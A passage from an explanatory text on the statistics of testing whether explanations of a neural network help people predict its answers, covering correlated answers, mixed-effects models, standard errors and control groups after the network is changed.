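where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Suppose five people give 20 answers each and $\rho$ is 0.1. The divisor is 2.9, so the 100 answers are worth about 34 independent ones. A score of 65% is then less than two standard deviations above 50%. Adding more questions for the same five people would help much less than adding people.

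Answers about the same photograph are related too, because an easy pair is easy for everyone. Bogani and colleagues dealt with both problems with mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that allows for differences between participants and between items. A simpler approach is to calculate one gain for each person and compare the groups' average gains, but this doesn't allow for differences between items.

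Suppose individual gains in the invented results have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two groups of 60 then has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 2.7 points. The 11-point advantage over the shuffled explanation is four times the standard error, so people almost certainly learned something from the content. The 5-point advantage over the original explanation is less than twice the standard error, too little to be confident that the feedback helped. With about 160 people per group, a 5-point difference would be three standard errors.

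If the feedback changed the network, the auditor has to record the logits again, because some of the correct answers will be different. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. A network that no longer uses feeders might be easier to predict from ordinary knowledge of birds, so people's scores could rise even if the new explanation taught them nothing. Each version of the network therefore needs its own group of people who see no explanation.
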